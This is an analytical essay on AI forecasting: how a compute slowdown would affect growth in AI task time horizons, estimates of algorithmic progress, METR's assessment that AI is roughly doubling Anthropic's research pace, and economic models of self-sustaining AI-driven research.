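Slower compute growth doesn't delay milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown. After that, each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes longer, so the delay grows with the number of doublings a milestone still requires. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes about two doublings, which add two years to the delay. Requiring higher reliability also adds doublings, because a model that completes tasks of some length half the time can complete only much shorter ones 80% of the time.

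Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, discusses a simple rule for how much a model's time horizon shrinks at higher success rates in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). If an AI agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, then a model that succeeds at 70-minute tasks 50% of the time succeeds at one-minute tasks 99% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, or 1.6 doublings behind. Its 98% horizon is about a thirty-fourth, or 5.1 doublings behind. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

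The paper's dates now look too late because they extrapolate from a seven-month doubling time, while the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. The table below applies the formula to the faster trend to show when AI would complete month-long tasks, assuming a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 and a constant risk of failure.

| Success rate | No slowdown | Compute growth halves in January 2029 | Compute growth halves in January 2027 |
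|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2028 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 80% | September 2028 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| 98% | October 2029 | August 2030 | August 2032 |

On these assumptions, a compute slowdown in 2029 comes too late to delay month-long tasks at 50% or 80% reliability, so the paper's delays of four and seven years disappear. It would still delay AI that can do these tasks reliably enough for demanding work. The bottom row is the least certain, because the risk of failure probably isn't constant. Ord is fairly convinced by a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, in which the risk falls as a task goes on. That would put high-reliability horizons even further behind. Hamilton's estimates at 99% differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

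### How fast methods improve

The model's link between compute and the horizon has some experimental support. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are families of open models, each trained in several sizes with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for the Llama models, which all trained on the same text regardless of size.

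However, the line flattens slightly for the largest models. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delay to week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. The authors also estimated many of the horizons from benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly, and the data cover only two model families.

This experiment held methods fixed, so it can't show whether better methods depend on more compute. If methods improved by 3.5x a year regardless of compute, slowing compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would slow effective compute growth from 14x to 7x. Growth in the horizon would then slow by 26% rather than 50%, and the horizon would take about 18 months to grow from 16 to 167 hours, instead of 27.

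Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and staff, with staff growing 1.6x a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%. In that version, the research workforce would have to grow nearly 7x a year to offset a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x. No company could hire that fast, so AI would have to do most of the extra work.

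If methods do improve independently of compute, the faster they improve, the more of a compute slowdown they could offset. Published estimates of their improvement range from 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things. The lowest, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes much of what developers have been improving. The best-known estimate, about 3x, is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who tracked how the compute needed for language models' initial training on text changed between 2012 and 2023.

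*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds 3x, but for the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score has been falling 5x to 10x a year, and about 3x a year remains after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Whitfill and colleagues get their 3.5x from the part of time-horizon growth that training compute doesn't explain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

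*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much less training compute a model needed each year to reach the same capability. Its main estimate is 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across families of models.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across levels is 16x a year, and the weighted average is 60x.

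MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. They often do this by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The small model benefits from the compute that somebody else used to train the stronger one. Rapid catch-up is important for competition, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve with less new compute.

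All of these estimates rest on thin data. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

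The next table shows what each estimate would mean if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year and methods improved regardless of compute.

| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Time from a 16-hour to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | 22 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 19 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 17 months |
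| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 15–16 months |

For a forecast of the slowdown, the source of past algorithmic progress matters more than its exact speed. Estimates of that speed from 3x upwards differ by a factor of 20, but the resulting times for the same step differ by less than four months. If methods depend on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the step takes 27 months.

### Where the improvements came from

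*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than 2x. Together, all the improvements tested, including the change in basic design, made the small model only 7.9x more efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7x. Historical estimates put the total gain for the period at about 22,000x.

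The missing gains appeared when the researchers trained larger models. Before 2017, most language models used the LSTM design, which reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. The transformer, which replaced it, can relate any part of a text directly to any other. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8x to 29x within the range of the experiments. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352x gain. Another 3.7x comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at larger scale. Together, these make up 88% of the gains the paper could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

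So much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been two old ideas becoming more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured improvement would have been much smaller without the increase in compute. This dependence on compute is more direct than the one in the time-horizon paper, where compute helps researchers discover better methods. Here, compute makes existing methods more valuable, and that gain would shrink as soon as training runs stopped growing so fast.

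However, the paper extrapolates a long way. Ho notes that its experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and it extends the results to around 10^23 FLOP. Its analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and it didn't test improvements in training data.

Better data may account for most of the gains in training efficiency. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At 10x a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from training on raw web pages to carefully selected text, and then to examples written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement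 learning. Better data can improve a model without a larger training run, although generating and testing the data also takes chips.

Past examples of new ideas that need little compute are harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* contrasts the transformer, which made training 10x to 50x more efficient at large scale, with multi-query attention, which made no difference to training efficiency. Finding good ideas also takes large experiments, because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

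Nobody has reliably separated the contributions of scale, data and new ideas, but recent progress suggests that compute growth and capability growth are not as closely tied as the formula requires. In the OpenAI data up to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. If that relationship had held, compute growth would have had to rise from about 3.3x a year to 8x for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about 3x a year, according to Epoch AI, and each dollar buys about 1.5x as much computing as the year before, so its compute has been growing about 4.5x a year. METR's study of Anthropic also found that faster compute scaling did not explain that company's acceleration.

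Methods must therefore have improved faster. With γ at 0.45 and compute growing 4x a year, a four-month doubling time implies algorithmic progress of about 24x a year. This is much closer to MIRI's estimate than to the usual 3x, which suggests that the estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. The figure is rough because γ comes from models that predate most reasoning training. Still, it makes an exact halving of progress look like the pessimistic end of the range, unless the recent gains came from a source developers can use only once.

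Any slowdown in capabilities would also lag behind the slowdown in compute. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months. But someone replying to *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because researchers would still be learning to use the chips they had. On that view, if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

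### The price of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the most likely source of one-off gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that developers can't sustain these gains for long by adding compute.

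Ord relied on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition called AIME. Letting the model reason with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, a gain roughly half as large. To match the gain from 100 times more reasoning compute, a developer would therefore need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, the figure he gives in the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Developers could manage increases of that size at first because they had started with so little reinforcement learning compute.

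Letting a model reason for longer is a cheaper way to get better answers than training it more, but it adds to the cost of every request. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

In February 2026, Ord expected only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the rest of training, and that developers could afford perhaps another tenfold increase after that. He expected compute scaling to be about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. If each increase in compute achieved half as much and compute also grew half as fast, its contribution to progress would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

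Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that new capabilities are expensive at first but argues that they quickly become cheaper, because smaller models learn to do the same work, models reason more concisely and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate is that costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year overall. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

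The reply also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have only a few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can more than double the gain from a given increase in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training.

Epoch is right that high running costs burden users only temporarily. If AI first does a task at ten times the cost of a human, prices falling 5x to 10x a year would close the gap in 12 to 17 months, so the use of each new capability would be delayed by a year or so. But this doesn't answer most of Ord's argument about the best models, because making last year's capabilities cheaper doesn't by itself produce next year's. That requires reinforcement learning to keep getting more efficient.

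Results from 2026 so far show no slowdown. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 16 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. At the index's original conversion rate, that gain is equivalent to the time horizon doubling about every four months. Some developers' models also handle long inputs more efficiently. Epoch AI found that the time GPT-5.6 takes to begin its answer grows with the square of the input's length, while for the Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion to the length.

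None of this contradicts Ord, who expected the slowdown to start later. Since reinforcement learning now uses most of the compute in training, developers have already used the first tenfold increase he described. If the index keeps rising by about 15 points a year through 2027, he was probably wrong about the timing. A slowdown could still be hard to see in these scores, because most benchmarks don't measure what an answer costs, and reinforcement learning improves models most on tasks that benchmarks can check.

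## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, methods could keep improving quickly even while compute grows more slowly. AI companies have long claimed such gains, but outsiders had no good way to check them. That changed somewhat in November 2026, when METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Later that month, the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real research than benchmarks imply.

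### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the project and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was not paid, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents.

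Anthropic withheld a few things from METR that it considered too sensitive, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and its staff still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

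Most of the public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one trend line. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which it can also apply to models it hasn't released. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause scores to start rising faster. Anthropic used more training compute in 2026 than in 2025, but it had also used more in 2025 than in 2024. Steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in scores, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it hadn't.

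That makes the result surprising, because ideas get harder to find and much of past progress depended on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to double the pace. According to figures from Whitfill and colleagues, compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 3.5x, so effective compute grows 14x a year. Doubling that pace on a log scale means growing 196x a year. If compute still grows only 4x, methods have to improve 49x. Anthropic's actual rates may be quite different, but any company that doubles its pace without faster compute growth has to get the whole increase from its methods and data.

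### How well the benchmark result holds up

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version still gave about 2x, though the full range was 1.1x to 2.9x.

Toby Ord reads the scores differently, and Rodriguez considers his reading the best objection she has seen. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a much larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4x. Todd had raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Mythos was new. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Anthropic could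 not keep making its models larger at that rate, so some of the gain would be progress brought forward from later years. Todd also pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up.

The three models Anthropic trained after Mythos are a small sample, but they are evidence against the view that Mythos was a one-off jump. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, one in August or September and one in September or October, and had released none of them when METR wrote. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, adding these models should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from the 1.7x that Anthropic gave in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9x. Mowshowitz emphasizes this increase, but accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos with no other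 change in pace.

Choosing what to compare Anthropic with is a harder problem. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated what those models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. METR also says it could be wrong if progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. If Anthropic's pace in those years was temporarily a fifth below normal, doubling it would be only a 1.6x speed-up over the normal pace.

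The tests add to the doubt because AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's best models now get nearly full marks on a growing number of them. METR thinks these limits could make the scores overstate or understate AI progress. Progress on checkable tasks may outpace progress on other tasks, but AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster even as AI has begun to help solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

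Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to such objections that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that they are only the part of the evidence Anthropic didn't redact. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This is a good reason to trust METR's judgement somewhat more than the public data alone would justify. But readers can't check that judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks.

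### Whether public models show it

Epoch's own index is public and also covers models from outside Anthropic. Its top score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the record would have gone from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 169 by the end of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 174, which is about five points above the trend, or roughly four months of progress.

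| Pace of the best public models since October 2025 | Expected top score at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 169 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 176 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 184 |

The actual score is closest to the middle row, so it fits METR's estimate for all developers and Ord's for Anthropic much better than it fits a doubling. But the first two rows differ by only seven points, and the choice of starting point affects the comparison. GPT-6 Astra was still on the old trend in September, so the excess is very recent. As Todd noted about Mythos, a single new score should barely change anyone's estimate of a trend. The next few releases will be better evidence, because the gap between an unchanged pace and one 1.4 times as fast will grow to about ten points by the end of May 2027.

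This doesn't refute METR's figure for Anthropic. A company that starts behind and doubles its pace raises the overall record only after it overtakes the others. Released models also trail the internal ones that raised METR's estimate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and said he came away convinced. Naam, using the same public record, agrees that Anthropic accelerated but attributes much of the acceleration to catching up with the frontier.

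The rate of 14 to 15 points a year already includes the acceleration from reasoning models that Epoch AI reported in April 2026. Scores would have to rise faster than that for the index to show AI speeding up AI research.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI's help alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. This factor is the AI-attributable acceleration. The same 80% makes it about 1.3x if the overall speed-up is Ord's 1.4x, and 2.6x if the speed-up is 3x.

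Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Part of what remains public is an argument by elimination. Compute did not start growing faster. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for a year.

The timing of the speedup is only weak evidence that AI caused it. Anthropic's scores began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code unaided for hours, but METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The case for 80% therefore has to rest on what kept the pace high during 2026, for which there is the least public evidence.

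In interviews, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. One said people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely by itself, though staff saw early signs of it doing so in several parts of the process. By Anthropic's own count, Claude did about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish in August 2026, under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year.

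Staff gave far higher numbers for their own productivity. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae explains that many came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

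The second reason, which would hold even if every answer were accurate, is that AI may speed up only part of the research process. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 54% as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, research would only double in speed. A company whose staff are 12 times as productive at their desks could therefore be making progress at about the rate METR estimates.

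METR has distrusted self-reports for some time. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own survey of AI users, also from May, gave reasons for that distrust (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. A preliminary look at what some respondents had published also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

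Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but has its own problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this means much less than eight times the research. Still, Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025 and that the same task takes no more lines. This may well be false, because AI models often write verbose code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

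### How Anthropic responded

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that describing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

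Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its public risk report of August 2026, it put the acceleration below a factor of two.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97x. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks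 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. According to Rodriguez, it states in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It is still evaluating the implications. It is unclear how Anthropic's incentives affect this claim, because crossing the threshold commits the company to expensive precautions, but rapid progress also appeals to investors. The filing is not independent confirmation, since Anthropic and METR used the same internal data.

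### How AI does on real research tasks

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that if AI were close to taking over AI research, it should be able to finish the tasks researchers actually give it. Benchmarks can't show this well because they consist of work that a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real research is messier.

OpenAI has published the most detailed data. In September 2026 it reported its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths. In November it extended the series and revised the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. From these data, Naam estimates that the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for some failures caused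 by researchers setting vague or impossible tasks, or by faults in the tools the AI uses.

On METR's benchmark tasks, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Naam extends that trend with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer needs for it, but an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that METR understood this difference. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three to four, or about two doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about eight months. If experts' speed advantage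 is smaller, the lag is longer, up to about 21 months.

A lag of that size would only delay the effects of AI on research. Naam's claim about growth is more important. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than it would have under METR's trend or in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark trends will be little help in predicting when AI could run research by itself. Even if the horizon on OpenAI's tasks did double every four months, it would take until late 2029 to grow from 16 minutes to a month of work, or until early 2032 at the older rate of doubling every seven months.

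However, four months is a short time to measure growth. On METR's trend, the horizon would have doubled only once, and a modest change in the tasks could hide that. The tasks probably change, because researchers give a model harder work when they see it improve. METR's benchmark keeps its tasks fixed, so better models score higher, but at OpenAI a better model may get more difficult assignments of the same length, and its success rate may hardly change.

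In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Naam welcomes the work as an effort to make benchmarks more realistic. He and METR could agree that the old tests are inadequate and still disagree about whether real ability is rising quickly.

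### The same observations, read differently

AI could double the pace of research even if its horizon on real tasks is short. METR's claim is mostly about AI assisting researchers. A researcher who hands Claude ten ideas doesn't need every attempt to work. If each has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 89%. The benefit then depends on how quickly the researcher can tell the successes from the failures. Checking ten attempts at a short experiment may take minutes, while checking ten attempts at a month-long project would take longer than doing it once by hand. AI could therefore speed up research a good deal while the tasks it does reliably are still minutes long, but it could not take research over at that point.

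So Naam's data are stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate for October 2026. The data also come from companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI's AI could be helping its researchers less than Claude helps Anthropic's, and nobody has published a study like METR's for OpenAI or monthly data like OpenAI's for Anthropic.

The two sides disagree more directly about the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The two sides may also disagree partly because they classify the same spending differently. Anthropic pays to run the AI agents that help with its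 research. An economist could count that money as an extra input, while METR would count the result as AI speeding up research.

They also disagree about what to conclude from the redactions. Shlegeris and Mowshowitz think the full case is stronger than the public trend line alone. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to say that AI will soon double its pace of progress and still withhold the evidence. He thinks OpenAI has set the standard that others should meet. METR saw far more than he did, and its staff changed their minds in a direction they had not expected. So did Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. That should move readers some way towards METR's estimate, though they have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust.

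METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident and its view changed several times as it learned more. That period ends in late 2027, before most forecasters expect growth in compute to slow. OpenAI's monthly data could provide an earlier test. If AI's usefulness in real research is growing as fast as the benchmarks imply, the 16-minute horizon should reach about two hours by October 2027.

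## Could AI-driven research keep progress fast if compute growth slows?

Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026, while the company was also adding chips and staff. To prevent a slowdown around 2030, AI would have to keep research moving quickly after that growth slows. Whether it can depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one, and on how many experiments they need to find it.

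### When progress can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. Better software gives a company more research effort from the same chips, because its AI researchers become more capable or need less compute to run. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Progress accelerates even on fixed chips if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, but if it less than doubles efficiency, each gain takes longer than the last and progress fades.

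The paper builds on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. With A for software efficiency and R for research effort, the model is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A and R both grow steadily, A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

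| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 90 months |

If the pattern in the top row continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so the return on research must fall at some point. The practical question is how much software improves before then.

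Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the top one. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument the economist Noah Smith summarises in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the outcome depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

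Full automation of research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, either. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

### The calculation from September 2026

AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return on research effort, the gain in capability from better methods, and the extra research effort that each gain in capability provides. The feedback loop between AI capability and research sustains itself if the product exceeds one.

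They estimate the return by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the second quantity, they use Epoch AI's finding that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that methods ten times as efficient add the same. The product then exceeds one if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

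The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point.

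The paper therefore concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but it also finds that the loop is getting stronger, because each extra point seems to help researchers more than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it relies on the older estimate that methods improve 3x a year, and newer estimates are higher. The next table recalculates the threshold, keeping growth in research effort at 3x a year.

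| Algorithmic progress per year | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3x | 15% |
| 3.5x | 13% |
| 6x | 9% |
| 10x | 7% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a main estimate of 6x, at which the loop would already be about strong enough to keep progress fast. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than 3x, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Until companies publish how they divide their research spending, outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

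METR's report came out about seven weeks after the paper, whose lead author also works at METR. The report doesn't clearly change the paper's result. If AI raised the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its old rate and compute growth stayed at 4x a year, methods must have improved about 2.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic's models have gained at least 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if that faster improvement took 2.5 times the research effort, AI has added at most 6% to research effort per point on average. That is less than the staff survey implied. The figure would be higher if extra effort brings diminishing returns, because the same improvement would then have taken more than 2.5 times the effort.

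The average could hide a steep recent rise, though. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring and a twelvefold one in October. If its models improved by 7 to 14 points in between, the reported gain rose by 8% to 16% per point, and the upper end of that range reaches the threshold. But these self-reports are weak evidence, and the surveys used different methods. Also, METR measured the pace of progress while Anthropic's inputs were growing, but the condition is about what would happen if they stopped growing.

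### Why cheap AI labour could run short of experiments

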